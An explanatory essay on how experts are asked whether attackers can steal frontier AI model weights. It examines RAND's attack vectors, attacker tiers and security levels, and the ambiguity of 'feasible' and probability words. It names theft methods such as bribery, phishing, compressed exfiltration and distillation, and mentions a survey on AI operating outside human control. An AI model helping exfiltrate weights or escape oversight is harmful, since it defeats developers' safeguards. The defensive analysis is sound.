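# Defining "feasible" when asking experts whether attackers can steal AI model weights

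## Why experts are asked whether model weights can be stolen

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to users. They are stored in a file, and anyone who can read the file can usually copy it. AI security researchers have not settled which attackers, if any, could copy such a file from a leading AI company. Those who study the question mostly ask experts which methods of theft are "feasible".

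"Feasible" can mean that an attack would probably work, that an attacker could pay for it, that it would take weeks rather than decades, or that the attacker would get away with it. Experts who interpret the question differently will rate the same attack differently, and their ratings feed into advice on how AI companies should protect themselves.

### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study of the problem by the US research organization RAND, concentrates on the weights because they are the product of everything expensive in developing a model: the computing power, the training data and the developer's improvements to the training method. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole the weights would avoid that cost and pay only to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent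 per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). At that price, the money that trained GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

Besides the weights, a thief mainly needs suitable hardware, some skill, and the model's architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and an attacker may be able to infer it from the weights. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, pointed out in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*) that theft also removes the developer's safeguards. The company can no longer monitor what people ask the model, and whoever holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

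Stolen weights take less work to exploit than other AI secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, compares them with stolen know-how, such as a better training method. A weight file gives its holder a working model without further research, while a training method helps only those who have the computers, data and engineers to use it.

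### Vectors, attempts and operations

An attack vector is one technique that can move an attacker closer to the weights. RAND listed 38 vectors in nine categories, from guessing passwords and exploiting out-of-date software to wiretaps, bribery and armed break-ins. A real theft would normally need several. In a typical chain Nevo described, the attacker sends an employee a message that runs malicious code on the employee's computer, moves from there to the company's servers, finds the weights, and sends a copy out. Each step can fail, and each may need a different technique.

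An operation is the whole planned effort by one attacker against one target, and an attempt is a single try at one attack vector within it. Suppose a criminal group sends deceptive emails to 40 employees, obtains one working password, and uses it to get into the third server it tries. This operation involves two attack vectors and 43 attempts. Someone who asks whether deceptive email is a feasible way to steal weights could mean one email, all 40, or everything the group did, and the chances of success differ greatly.

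### What the public knows about thefts so far

Experts are asked because nobody outside the intelligence services, and perhaps nobody inside them, knows how many operations have tried to steal AI developers' weights or how many have succeeded. With those two numbers, a forecaster could start from a base rate, meaning the share of past cases with a given outcome. If ten of 200 known operations had succeeded, for example, the base rate would be 5 percent.

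In 2024 RAND knew of one leak, or arguably two, in which a developer permanently lost control of a model that was then near the front of the field. The clearer case is Llama, which Meta developed in 2023 and gave to people who applied through an online form. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks*, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link from which anyone could download two versions of it. The other case is Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral. An employee of one of Mistral's customers uploaded it anonymously to a public website in 2024.

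Neither leak shows whether an outsider can take weights from a company that is trying hard to keep them. Meta was giving Llama out freely and intended to publish it, and Mistral had already distributed Miqu to customers. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that this was not the kind of event that worried the RAND team. The leaks do show that a model is hard to keep private once many people have it.

Since then, news reports and company statements have described several incidents that come close to weight theft. None establishes that an outsider copied the finished weights of a leading model.

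The nearest case is a pair of break-ins in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In the first, intruders misused internal credentials to get into customer accounts. According to the company, quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. Later that month, intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider and accessed "datasets and other AI-related data". Neither article identifies the owners of the incomplete models or establishes that the intruders took copies that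 would run.

In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Mythos, a model Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release, had been accessed by a handful of people in a private online chat, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. They used the running model without authorization, which is different from possessing its weights. A month earlier, Anthropic had leaked 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, but that leak didn't include any weights either.

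Distillation is harder to classify. A company that distills a rival's model sends it huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this to leading American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes one campaign of more than 13 million exchanges to the Chinese developer MiniMax. Such a campaign doesn't copy the weight file, but the international incident database behind OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) classifies it as theft. RAND also includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors, because its study covered mimicry of weights as well as copying. Two careful people could therefore count either zero or six thefts in 2026, depending on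 whether they include distillation.

### Why the missing cases matter

A short list of known thefts is little reassurance, because most thefts probably don't come to light. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim doesn't find anything missing. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers whom analysts link to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in a routine software update. They then spent about 14 months undetected in the networks of more than 200 organizations, including a cybersecurity firm and the Pentagon. AI companies can also be slow to notice thefts. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes attackers who collected users' prompts from three AI hosting firms for months before researchers caught them.

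State operations are the best hidden. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also cites a 2013 newspaper report, based on leaked documents, that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. Any count of detected attacks therefore overrepresents clumsy attackers, and RAND warns that an analysis based on it would systematically underestimate what the best attackers can do.

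The evidence is thus good for the least capable attackers but poor for the most capable. Nevo noted that defenders see tens of thousands of attacks by amateurs and opportunists every year and understand them well, but that there is "huge uncertainty" about the most capable states.

Even a full list of past thefts would soon be out of date, because the difficulty of stealing weights keeps changing. In 2024, RAND assumed that the size of leading models, which run to terabytes, makes them easier to guard because a huge transfer takes time and attracts attention. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examined attackers who compress the weights before secretly sending them out of a data center over a network, and found that compression raises the risk. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file takes about 23 days to transfer, and a version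 one-tenth the size takes a little over two. An expert who in 2024 called such a theft infeasible because of the file's size might have to answer differently now, even if no company's defenses had become worse.

### Asking experts, and what depends on the answers

Expert elicitation is a planned way to get judgments from experts, usually as scores or probabilities, when data are scarce. Engineers and risk analysts use it for events too rare to count. Unlike in informal consultation, the organizers choose the participants deliberately, ask each of them the same defined questions, and combine the answers by a method they can describe.

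RAND's 2024 study drew on 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and the rest included government security officials, prominent people from the security industry and specialists in insider threats. The 2026 study of know-how consulted 20 experts. Such people have seen break-ins at other organizations, and some have seen classified cases, so their judgments draw on information that no public list contains. However, outsiders cannot check that information. If an official rates an attack as easy because of a secret operation, readers see only the rating.

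Those ratings have practical consequences. RAND sorted attackers into five tiers, which it calls operational capacities, and defined five security levels to match.

| | Operational capacity (the attacker) | Security level (the protection) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 covers amateur attempts, such as a hobbyist's. | SL1 can likely stop amateurs. |
| 2 | OC2 covers opportunistic efforts by professional hackers. | SL2 can likely stop most of those efforts. |
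| 3 | OC3 covers cybercrime syndicates and also insiders, such as a disgruntled employee. | SL3 can likely stop syndicates and insiders. |
| 4 | OC4 covers the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, mostly state agencies. | SL4 can likely stop most of those standard operations. |
| 5 | OC5 covers the few top-priority operations of the most capable states. | SL5 could plausibly stop most of those operations. |

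The experts rated how feasible each attack vector was for each tier of attacker, and RAND used the ratings to help decide which protections belong at which security level. Broadly, a protection enters at the lowest level whose matching attacker was rated above the minimum for the relevant attack. Eight of the 38 vectors received the minimum rating for OC1 to OC3 and a higher one for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals and insiders can leave out some protections that a company worried about states needs. The measures that first appear at SL4 include hardware that caps how fast data can leave the weight store and a ban on devices nearby. If the experts had thought a crime syndicate slightly more able to carry out the attacks these measures block, RAND's rule would have pointed to SL3 for them instead. RAND also adjusted the levels in further rounds of consultation, and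 it offers them as benchmarks rather than a compliance standard.

The line between SL3 and SL4 matters now because leading AI companies appear to be just below it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts their security at roughly SL3, which is enough to stop criminals and insiders but not states. Going further is expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting know-how at the top two levels would involve shielded facilities, government-standard vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel, some of it perhaps impossible without a government's help. If experts overestimate how feasible attacks are, companies pay for measures they don't need, while an underestimate leaves the weights within a state's reach.

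Some experts told RAND's researchers that ordinary industry practice already keeps out the most capable states, while others said that no physically possible defense would. Nevo thinks the evidence rules out the first view and that the second exaggerates, since states have sometimes failed to get information they wanted. Much of this is real disagreement about what attackers can do, but experts can also give different answers when they agree on all the facts.

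In a hypothetical bribery case, a retired intelligence officer and the security chief of an AI company agree that a crime syndicate could identify an employee with access to the weights and has the money to bribe them. They also agree that similar groups have bribed staff at other technology firms, and that such attempts succeed about one time in twenty. Asked whether the attack is feasible, the officer says yes, because the syndicate has everything it needs to try and such attacks have worked before. The security chief says no, because nineteen in twenty attempts fail. Both answers are correct, because the officer took "feasible" to mean that the syndicate is able to mount the attack, while the security chief took it to mean that the attack would probably succeed.

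## What "feasible" can mean

"Feasible" can have at least five meanings, and the retired officer and the security chief in the bribery case used two of them. The table defines five meanings for an attacker who wants a working copy of one model's weights.

| Meaning | Definition | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Technically possible | Someone with unlimited resources could get past the defenses that actually exist and leave with a working copy. | Yes or no |
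| Within this attacker's means | The named attacker has the people, money, tools and access that at least one way of doing this needs, or could get them in the time allowed. | Yes or no |
| Likely to succeed if tried | If the named attacker mounts the operation, its probability of success is above a stated threshold. | A conditional probability |
| Likely to be tried and to succeed | The probability that the attacker mounts the operation within a stated period, and that it succeeds, is above a stated threshold. | A probability |
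| Worth the cost and risk | The attacker's expected gain is larger than its expected cost, including the cost of getting caught. | A comparison of two amounts |

An attack can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose an attacker with little fear of arrest can spend $10,000 on deceptive emails for a 1 percent chance of stealing weights worth $100 million to it. The attack will probably fail, but its expected gain of $1 million is far more than its cost.

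### One break-in, five answers

An armed break-in at a data center, one of the attack vectors on RAND's list, has the opposite profile. Suppose a state is considering sending soldiers into a rival country to seize the servers that hold a leading model's weights. The figures below are invented for illustration.

The raid is technically possible. Guards, fences and locked doors delay intruders until the police arrive, and a large enough force could overpower them. Most attacks that experts discuss are possible in this sense, so this definition does little to identify which ones to worry about.

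It is also within the state's means, since the state has trained soldiers, transport and money. A hobbyist would lack the means, even though the building and its guards are the same.

Whether the raid is likely to succeed if tried depends on the facts and on what probability counts as "likely". If the soldiers have a 60 percent chance of getting in, finding the right machines and bringing them home, an expert who takes "likely" to mean more than half will say yes, but one who requires 90 percent will say no.

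But the state is very unlikely to both try and succeed. An armed raid on foreign soil could start a war, so suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the state orders one in the coming year. The chance of a successful raid that year is then 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006, or 0.06 percent.

To find out whether the raid is worth the cost and risk, the state would compare two amounts:

expected gain = p × V

expected cost = C + q × L

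Here p is the probability that the raid succeeds, V is what the weights are worth to the state, C is what the raid costs, q is the probability that the victim identifies the attacker, and L is what the state loses if that happens. Suppose p is 60 percent, V is $2 billion, C is $50 million, q is 95 percent and L, mostly from sanctions and military retaliation, is $20 billion. The expected gain is $1.2 billion and the expected cost is $19.05 billion, so the raid is a very bad idea.

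Now suppose the two countries are already at war. The rival has few further ways to retaliate, so L falls to $500 million and the expected cost drops to $525 million, less than half the expected gain. If the chance that the state orders the raid rises to 20 percent, the chance of a successful raid that year becomes 12 percent. The first three answers stay the same because the soldiers and guards haven't changed.

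### Whether an attack starts and whether it succeeds

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for federal agencies, keeps two of these ideas apart. Assessors who follow NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) first judge how likely an attacker is to start an attack within a stated period. They then judge how likely the attack is to do harm once it has started, and finally they combine the two judgments. If T stands for "the attacker tries" and S for "the attack succeeds", the equivalent in probabilities is:

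P(T and S) = P(T) × P(S | T)

The last term is the conditional probability of success, given that the attacker tries.

NIST offers a five-step scale for each judgment, from "very low" to "very high", and a table for combining the ratings. The table rates the overall likelihood as "low" for an attack that someone will almost certainly start but that is highly unlikely to do harm. An example might be amateurs guessing passwords at a company where every login also needs a physical key. The peacetime raid is also rated "low", because there is a very low chance that the state orders it and a moderate chance that it works.

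Anyone who sees only the combined rating can't tell what is keeping the weights safe. The physical keys stop the password guessers no matter how many try. The state's reluctance is the main thing preventing the raid, and it could disappear within a week of a political crisis, long before the company could build a stronger data center.

Asking for a single rating of whether a raid is "feasible" also makes experts guess about things outside their field. A company's security engineers may have a good idea of how a raid on their building would go, but little idea of what a foreign government intends. An intelligence analyst may know more about the government's intentions than about the building's security. If the organizer asks separately whether the attackers would try and whether they would succeed, each expert can answer the question they know about.

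NIST's second judgment covers any harm, including injuries and damage to buildings, not just stolen information. A raid in which guards die and the soldiers leave without the weights would count as harmful even though the theft failed. NIST's ratings are also scores rather than true probabilities, according to a footnote in the guide. "Moderate" runs from 21 to 79 on a 100-point scale, so raids with a 25 percent and a 75 percent chance of success would get the same rating.

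The two judgments also affect each other. NIST describes "threat shifting", in which attackers respond to good defenses by waiting, choosing a weaker target, adding resources or changing their method. Better defenses can therefore make an attack less likely to start as well as less likely to succeed. This makes "if tried" ambiguous. A state that chose to go ahead with the raid would probably have found a weakness first, so its chance of success might be 80 percent. If the expert is meant to imagine a state that goes ahead whether or not it has found one, 60 percent might be right.

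### What people hear in probability words

Even when a question is clearly about the chance of success if an attack is tried, experts who answer in words can misunderstand one another. The best-known example is in Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay for fellow US intelligence analysts. In March 1951, Kent's office issued an estimate that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, who had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the sentence what odds they had meant, and their figures ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

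The phrase "serious possibility" also blurred the distinction that NIST draws. *NIE 29 1* (1951), a follow-up estimate, reported that the Soviet Union's satellite states had become more able to attack Yugoslavia with little warning and were continuing their preparations. The analysts had no new evidence on whether Moscow had decided to attack, but they still wrote that events gave "added emphasis" to the "serious possibility".

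Kent's remedy was a table that assigned numbers to five phrases. "Probable", for example, meant 75 percent, give or take about 12. He left "possible" out of the table and wanted analysts to use it only when they could not estimate the odds. He pointed out that any horse in a race can possibly win, even one with three legs. "Feasible" has the same ambiguity as "could", which Kent noticed analysts using both for something that might happen and for something a country was capable of doing.

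Different professions also used the same words differently. Kent found that specialists who interpreted aerial photographs called an identification "possible" when it was more likely than the alternatives, where he would have said "probable". Company security staff and former intelligence officers on the same panel could easily mean different things by "feasible".

Kent's story is about one committee. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports an experiment on the same problem with 223 volunteers, who read 13 sentences taken or adapted from a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. They estimated the probability that each sentence was meant to convey. The IPCC officially defines "very likely" as more than 90 percent, "likely"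 as more than 66, "unlikely" as less than 33 and "very unlikely" as less than 10.

The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups. The first saw only the words, and the second could also look up the IPCC's definitions in a table. The third saw the IPCC's percentage range beside each term, and the fourth saw a narrower range within the IPCC's.

The volunteers' best estimates fell outside the official range 53 percent of the time when the sentences contained no numbers, and 41 percent of the time when they did. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent. Among those who saw no numbers in the text, the median estimate was 33 percent for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The lookup table helped only slightly. When the volunteers gave the lowest and highest probability they thought each term allowed, 19 percent of their ranges agreed fully with the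 IPCC's if the table was available, compared with 13 percent if it was not.

These volunteers were not experts, but experts seem to have the same problem. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, ten of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 percent or less, and one took it to mean 8 percent. The paper suggests that some forecasters may regard even a 10 percent chance of setting off an avalanche as high. Security experts might likewise regard a small chance of losing a leading model's weights as high.

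Official definitions don't always agree either. The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as less than 10 percent, but the US intelligence guidelines tested in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) define it as 5 to 20 percent. "Likely" starts at 66 percent for the IPCC and 60 percent for NATO, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

"Feasible" is less well defined than any of these terms. It has no agreed range, although RAND rates feasibility on its own five-point scale. A range would not be enough, because people would first have to agree on what the number measures. "Likely" always refers to a probability, but two of the five meanings of "feasible" don't involve one. The other three can give very different probabilities. For the peacetime raid, the chance of success if tried is 60 percent, while the chance that the state tries and succeeds is 0.06 percent.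 These differ by a factor of 1,000, compared with a factor of four among Kent's colleagues, whose answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

### The clairvoyance test

Numbers also don't help much when the event is vague. Budescu and colleagues give the example of an IPCC statement that a "large abrupt transition" in an ocean current is very unlikely. Two readers could agree on what "very unlikely" means and still disagree about which changes count as large and abrupt. The researchers advise authors to define events as precisely as possible before attaching probabilities to them.

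The clairvoyance test checks whether a definition is precise enough. It comes from Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor who helped found decision analysis, the formal study of making choices under uncertainty. The question's writer imagines a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and the future but has no special insight into what the question means. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking for clarification.

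"Can a state steal the weights?" fails badly. The clairvoyant would have to ask at least the following:

- Does "can" mean that theft is possible, within the state's means, likely to work, likely to happen or worth the risk? If the answer is a probability, how high does it have to be?
- Is "a state" any state at all, a typical one or a particular one? Does a criminal gang count if a state pays it?
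- Is this a routine operation or a national priority, and how much may the state spend?
- Does "steal" include distillation, or using the running model without permission? What if the state orders a company on its own territory to hand over the file?
- Which company's weights, and which model's? Would an unfinished version count, or a compressed copy that performs worse, or an encrypted copy without the key?
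- Does the copy have to come from the developer's own servers, or would a cloud provider's or a customer's do?
- By what date must the state have the weights?
- Does the state face today's defenses or the ones in place when it attacks, and may the company strengthen them in response?
- May the state mount only one operation, or as many as it likes?
- Does the theft still count if the company finds out, either during the operation or afterward?

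Even if each of these ten points allowed only two readings, the experts could be answering any of 1,024 different questions. A version that comes much closer to passing is whether a named state's agencies will, by the end of 2027, copy a named model's complete, usable weights from its developer's servers without permission. An expert's answer would depend on both whether the state tries and whether it succeeds, so it would not show how well the defenses would hold up against an attempt.

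Questions about success "if tried" are harder to fit to the test. If the state never tries, even a clairvoyant has no outcome to look up, so the question needs a rule for that case, such as declaring it void. The test also checks only whether a question has a clear meaning. A clairvoyant would know about a theft that stayed secret forever, but nobody else could use it to check the experts' forecasts.

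A recent survey shows how hard it is to interpret answers when the event is loosely described. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, reports the views of 111 national security practitioners and experts, most of them current or former US officials. It reports no question about theft of weights, although written answers mentioned it as a possible result of poor cybersecurity. Respondents did estimate the probability that AI "operates outside human control" within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, with clusters near both ends.

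Some of that spread is probably real disagreement about the future. But several respondents described loss of control as a slow erosion of human oversight rather than a sudden failure. Someone picturing slow erosion could reasonably give a much higher number than someone imagining an AI system that escapes, even if both expected the same things to happen. The published figures don't show how much of the spread comes from these different definitions.

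### The case for leaving the word loose

Experts are more willing to answer a question about feasibility if it leaves the term undefined. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that people often prefer words to numbers when they talk about uncertainty, perhaps for strategic reasons. A former official may be willing to call an attack feasible but not to give it a 35 percent chance, because the number could prove embarrassing or hint at something secret. Precise questions also take more time. RAND's 38 attack vectors and five attacker tiers make 190 combinations, and asking about each one in all five senses of "feasible" would take 950 questions.

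Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected on more principled grounds. They thought that giving exact odds implied more knowledge than an analyst could have, and that a looser phrase like "may well" gave readers the right general impression. The IPCC had similar reasons for using words. Some of the events it describes are ambiguous, the uncertainty is hard to measure, and a vague term lets authors who disagree accept the same sentence.

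Disagreement about the meaning can also be useful. If company staff take "feasible" to mean "likely to happen to us" and intelligence officers take it to mean "within a state's means", an organizer learns what each group worries about. Sometimes the answers reveal a gap in the question. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked cybersecurity respondents how confident they were that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its scope. The question didn't describe the system, and 48 percent answered that it "depends entirely on implementation".

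Such disagreements usually stay hidden. Those respondents could object because the survey gave them an option for it, but an expert who has to choose between "feasible" and "infeasible" will normally pick one. Budescu and colleagues call the result an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that everyone else understands a word as they do. Kent's board had approved its sentence without noticing that some members thought an attack probable and others improbable, and found out only because a reader asked. An organizer who wants to learn from different interpretations has to ask each expert what they meant, and their answers then define the word.

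Experts' reluctance to give numbers is a better argument, but it applies mostly to single numbers. An expert can give a range such as 20 to 60 percent, and readers seem to notice how wide it is. In the IPCC experiment, volunteers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves. An expert with no basis for any number can use "possible" in Kent's sense, which at least makes clear that they are not estimating the odds.

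Leaving "feasible" undefined is most useful in a first interview, when the organizer doesn't yet know which distinctions matter. It is much riskier in ratings that other people will average, publish or use to set a company's security budget, because those people can't ask what each expert meant.

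## How RAND defined and scored feasibility

In its 2024 study of model weights, RAND told experts what "feasible" meant, which organizers rarely do. It chose a meaning close to "likely to succeed if tried", one of the five set out above. It asked experts for a score from 1 to 5, with each score standing for a range of probabilities.

| Score | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20 percent |
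| 2 | 20 to 40 percent |
| 3 | 40 to 60 percent |
| 4 | 60 to 80 percent |
| 5 | More than 80 percent |

RAND scored bribery, for example, as 1 for amateurs (OC1) and opportunistic professionals (OC2), 4 for crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) and for standard state operations (OC4), and 5 for top-priority state operations (OC5). On this scale, the retired officer and the security chief in the earlier bribery case would each have to estimate the syndicate's chance of success and pick the matching score, rather than answer yes or no. They would still need to agree on who the victim is and what counts as success, so RAND gave the experts definitions of those too.

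### How the experts arrived at the scores

Experts first estimated feasibility on the five-point scale. RAND's researchers then showed experts tentative scores and asked what should change. Finally, the researchers held workshops where the experts could argue about the scores in person.

The experts had 190 scores to discuss, one for each combination of vector and tier. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. An expert who left a score alone may therefore have agreed with it or may have known nothing about the attack. Only six of the 32 experts were government national security personnel, so the scores for the most secret state operations may depend on what a few people knew. The published table does not show how many experts informed each score.

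Tentative scores can also cause anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have already seen. An expert who would have given wiretapping a 2 might settle on 3 after seeing a tentative 4. That could be an improvement, if the 4 came from someone who knew of a successful case, or it could be mere deference, and readers can't tell which from the final score.

RAND describes the results as a rough, rounded average. Some experts gave ranges or answered in words, so the researchers could not calculate an exact average. They aimed instead for a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, and had to decide how to weigh a remark like "hard, but I've seen it done" against another expert's score of 4.

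They also disregarded claims that the evidence directly contradicted. For example, they would not count an expert's claim that no criminal group could carry out an attack that several groups had already carried out. This filter is more likely to raise scores than to lower them. Known cases can refute a claim that an attack is infeasible, but the best attackers' operations mostly stay secret, so a lack of known cases can't refute a claim that an attack is feasible. It is also hard to estimate the probability of success from a few known successful attacks without knowing how many attempts failed.

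RAND filtered its list of vectors in a similar way. It included a vector if the researchers found evidence of its use in real attacks, if several experts testified to secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely. Every listed vector had therefore already passed some test of being possible, which may partly explain why none of the 38 scored a 1 for top-priority state operations.

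### What a score covers

A score is the chance that a single operation succeeds, however many attempts it includes. This definition is hard to apply to patient attackers. If a state agency fails in March and returns in June with the same team and a new method, that could be one operation or two. An expert who counts it as one will give a higher score than an expert who counts it as two.

RAND scored attacks against "an average tech company with only ubiquitously available security mechanisms", which it equates with SL1, the lowest security level. Such a company uses multifactor authentication, commercial security products and basic staff training. Leading AI companies seem to be closer to SL3, so the scores probably overstate an attacker's chances against them. For example, standard state operations scored a 5 for finding extra, poorly guarded copies of sensitive data. A company at SL2 keeps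 its weights only on servers and monitors copies across its network, so the same attacker might find none.

The low baseline suits the study's purpose of working out which protections a company needs. If the experts had imagined a company that already had those protections, many attacks would have scored low because the protections worked, which would have made the protections look unnecessary.

Some attacks target defenses that an average company doesn't have, such as an air gap (a separation between a computer system and outside networks). For vectors aimed at a specific defense, RAND therefore assumed that the victim has it, which makes scores hard to compare across vectors. For example, top-priority state operations scored a 3 both for breaking into tamper-resistant hardware and for exploiting badly configured systems, but RAND scored the first against a company with specialized equipment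 and the second against an ordinary company.

Experts also can't always tell which defenses to assume. An armed break-in has to overcome any guards. The SL1 benchmark relies on cloud providers' data centers, but guards don't appear on the list of measures until SL2. One expert might therefore imagine a heavily guarded cloud data center, while another imagines an office with a receptionist.

Under RAND's definition, an attack succeeds if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if the theft needs further steps. RAND's example is a software flaw that lets an attacker run code on a random company device. The attack succeeds if this brings the attacker closer to the weights, but fails if the device has no useful permissions. Crime syndicates and insiders scored a 5 for social engineering, which covers tricks such as deceptive emails. The score means they are very likely to get something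 useful out of an employee, not that they are very likely to get the weights. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether some attacks help directly, such as stealing a password that opens only the company's chat system, where an engineer has mentioned which server holds the weights.

### Three probabilities in one number

Each score combines three conditions. The target must have the weakness, the attacker must be able to exploit it, and the attacker must be willing to go ahead despite the cost and risk. In symbols:

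P(success) = P(V) × P(A | V) × P(W | V and A)

V means the vulnerability exists, A that the attacker can exploit it, and W that the attacker is willing to. RAND published only the combined score, and two attacks can get the same score for very different reasons. Military takeover and intentional backdoors, which are weaknesses someone has deliberately built into a security product, both scored a 2 for top-priority state operations. Suppose an army would almost certainly succeed in seizing a data center, but there is only a 30 percent chance that its government would accept the consequences, while an intelligence agency would readily use a backdoor but has only a 30 percent chance of being able to. The chance of success is about 30 percent in both cases. A war could quickly make the government more willing to seize the data center, but it would hardly change the agency's ability to use a backdoor.

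For willingness, the experts were to consider only whether the attacker would go through with an attack "when necessary to steal model weights". They were therefore imagining an attacker who already wants the weights and can't get them without a break-in. This explains why armed break-ins scored a 4 for top-priority state operations, although the invented peacetime raid in the previous section had only a 0.06 percent chance of happening and succeeding in a given year. The score still isn't the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, because an attacker who backs out counts as a failure.

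The score for military takeover may also depend on whose army the expert has in mind. Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes that a foreign country is trying to take the weights secretly, but soldiers could not occupy a data center in secret. The real case that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount from the 2024 study is the 2021 coup in Myanmar, in which the country's own military broke into data centers nationwide. An expert who was thinking of a company's own government could justify a much higher score than 2.

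A vector's score covers the attacker's ability to carry out any earlier attacks it depends on. An intruder must get in before expanding their access, for example by giving an ordinary account an administrator's powers. The 5 that syndicates and insiders scored for expanding access already covers the chance of getting in, so multiplying it by the chance that a deceptive email works would count the email twice. The scores are therefore a poor basis for calculating the probability of a complete theft, even if one treats them as exact numbers.

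### Which attacker and which year

Under RAND's definitions, a score applies to whichever attacker in the tier is most capable of the attack. But a note under the table of scores refers to "a single arbitrary actor" from the tier, which sounds like one picked at random. Suppose a tier consists of nine gangs that each have a 10 percent chance of success and one insider with a 70 percent chance. The score is 4 if it applies to the insider, but 1 if it applies to an attacker picked at random, who has a 16 percent chance. The first reading is safer because the experts received the definitions during the discussions.

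The scores also describe feasibility at the time of the study. RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks. Distillation, one of the AI-specific attacks, scored only a 2 for both syndicates and standard state operations. An expert scoring it today would have good reason to go higher because of the recent accusations against Chinese firms, although these don't establish how much of the American models' ability those firms obtained.

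### The 20 percent cutoff

RAND's rule for assigning protections counts an attack as feasible if it scores above 1, which means it has more than a 20 percent chance of success. An attack with an 18 percent chance therefore counts as infeasible. That cutoff may be reasonable for an ordinary company's files, but if the weights are worth $2 billion, an 18 percent chance of losing them is an expected loss of $360 million.

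RAND's scores let us count how many of the 38 vectors would be feasible for each tier under this cutoff and two stricter ones.

| Cutoff for "feasible" | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 1 (more than 20 percent) | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |
| Score above 2 (more than 40 percent) | 3 | 5 | 19 | 29 | 36 |
| Score above 3 (more than 60 percent) | 0 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

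The cutoff affects the number of feasible vectors about as much as the attacker does. That number is 29 for a crime syndicate or insider with a 20 percent cutoff, for a standard state operation with a 40 percent cutoff, and for a top-priority state operation with a 60 percent cutoff. Two experts who agreed on every score but used different cutoffs could therefore disagree about which attackers a company should worry about.

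The rule also treats all scores above 1 the same. Bribery scored a 4 and wiretapping a 2 for syndicates and insiders, so both call for protection at SL3. Confusing a 3 with a 5 therefore makes no difference to the result, but confusing a 1 with a 2 can change it. Suppose six experts give an attack a 1 and four give it a 2. The average is 1.4, which rounds down to 1, and the attack doesn't count. If one expert moves from 1 to 2, the average becomes 1.5, which rounds up to 2, and the company needs a protection one level earlier.

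The researchers did not apply the rule mechanically. For wiretapping, for example, SL3 requires regular sweeps for unauthorized devices, but the requirement to protect the weight store itself against eavesdropping first appears at SL4. RAND says the levels also reflect how protections interact and the need for several layers of defense in case one fails.

### Where the experts agreed

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary digital attacks, such as those that exploit software flaws or stolen passwords. Their views varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence (which includes bribery and planted employees), and hard-to-reach data and networks. RAND notes especially varied opinions on side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers data from the signals a device gives off, and on access to a large supply of zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor hasn't yet found.

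Most experts agreed that nobody could be confident about whether the AI-specific attacks were feasible. The experts also increasingly agreed about insiders, whom they generally considered a major risk.

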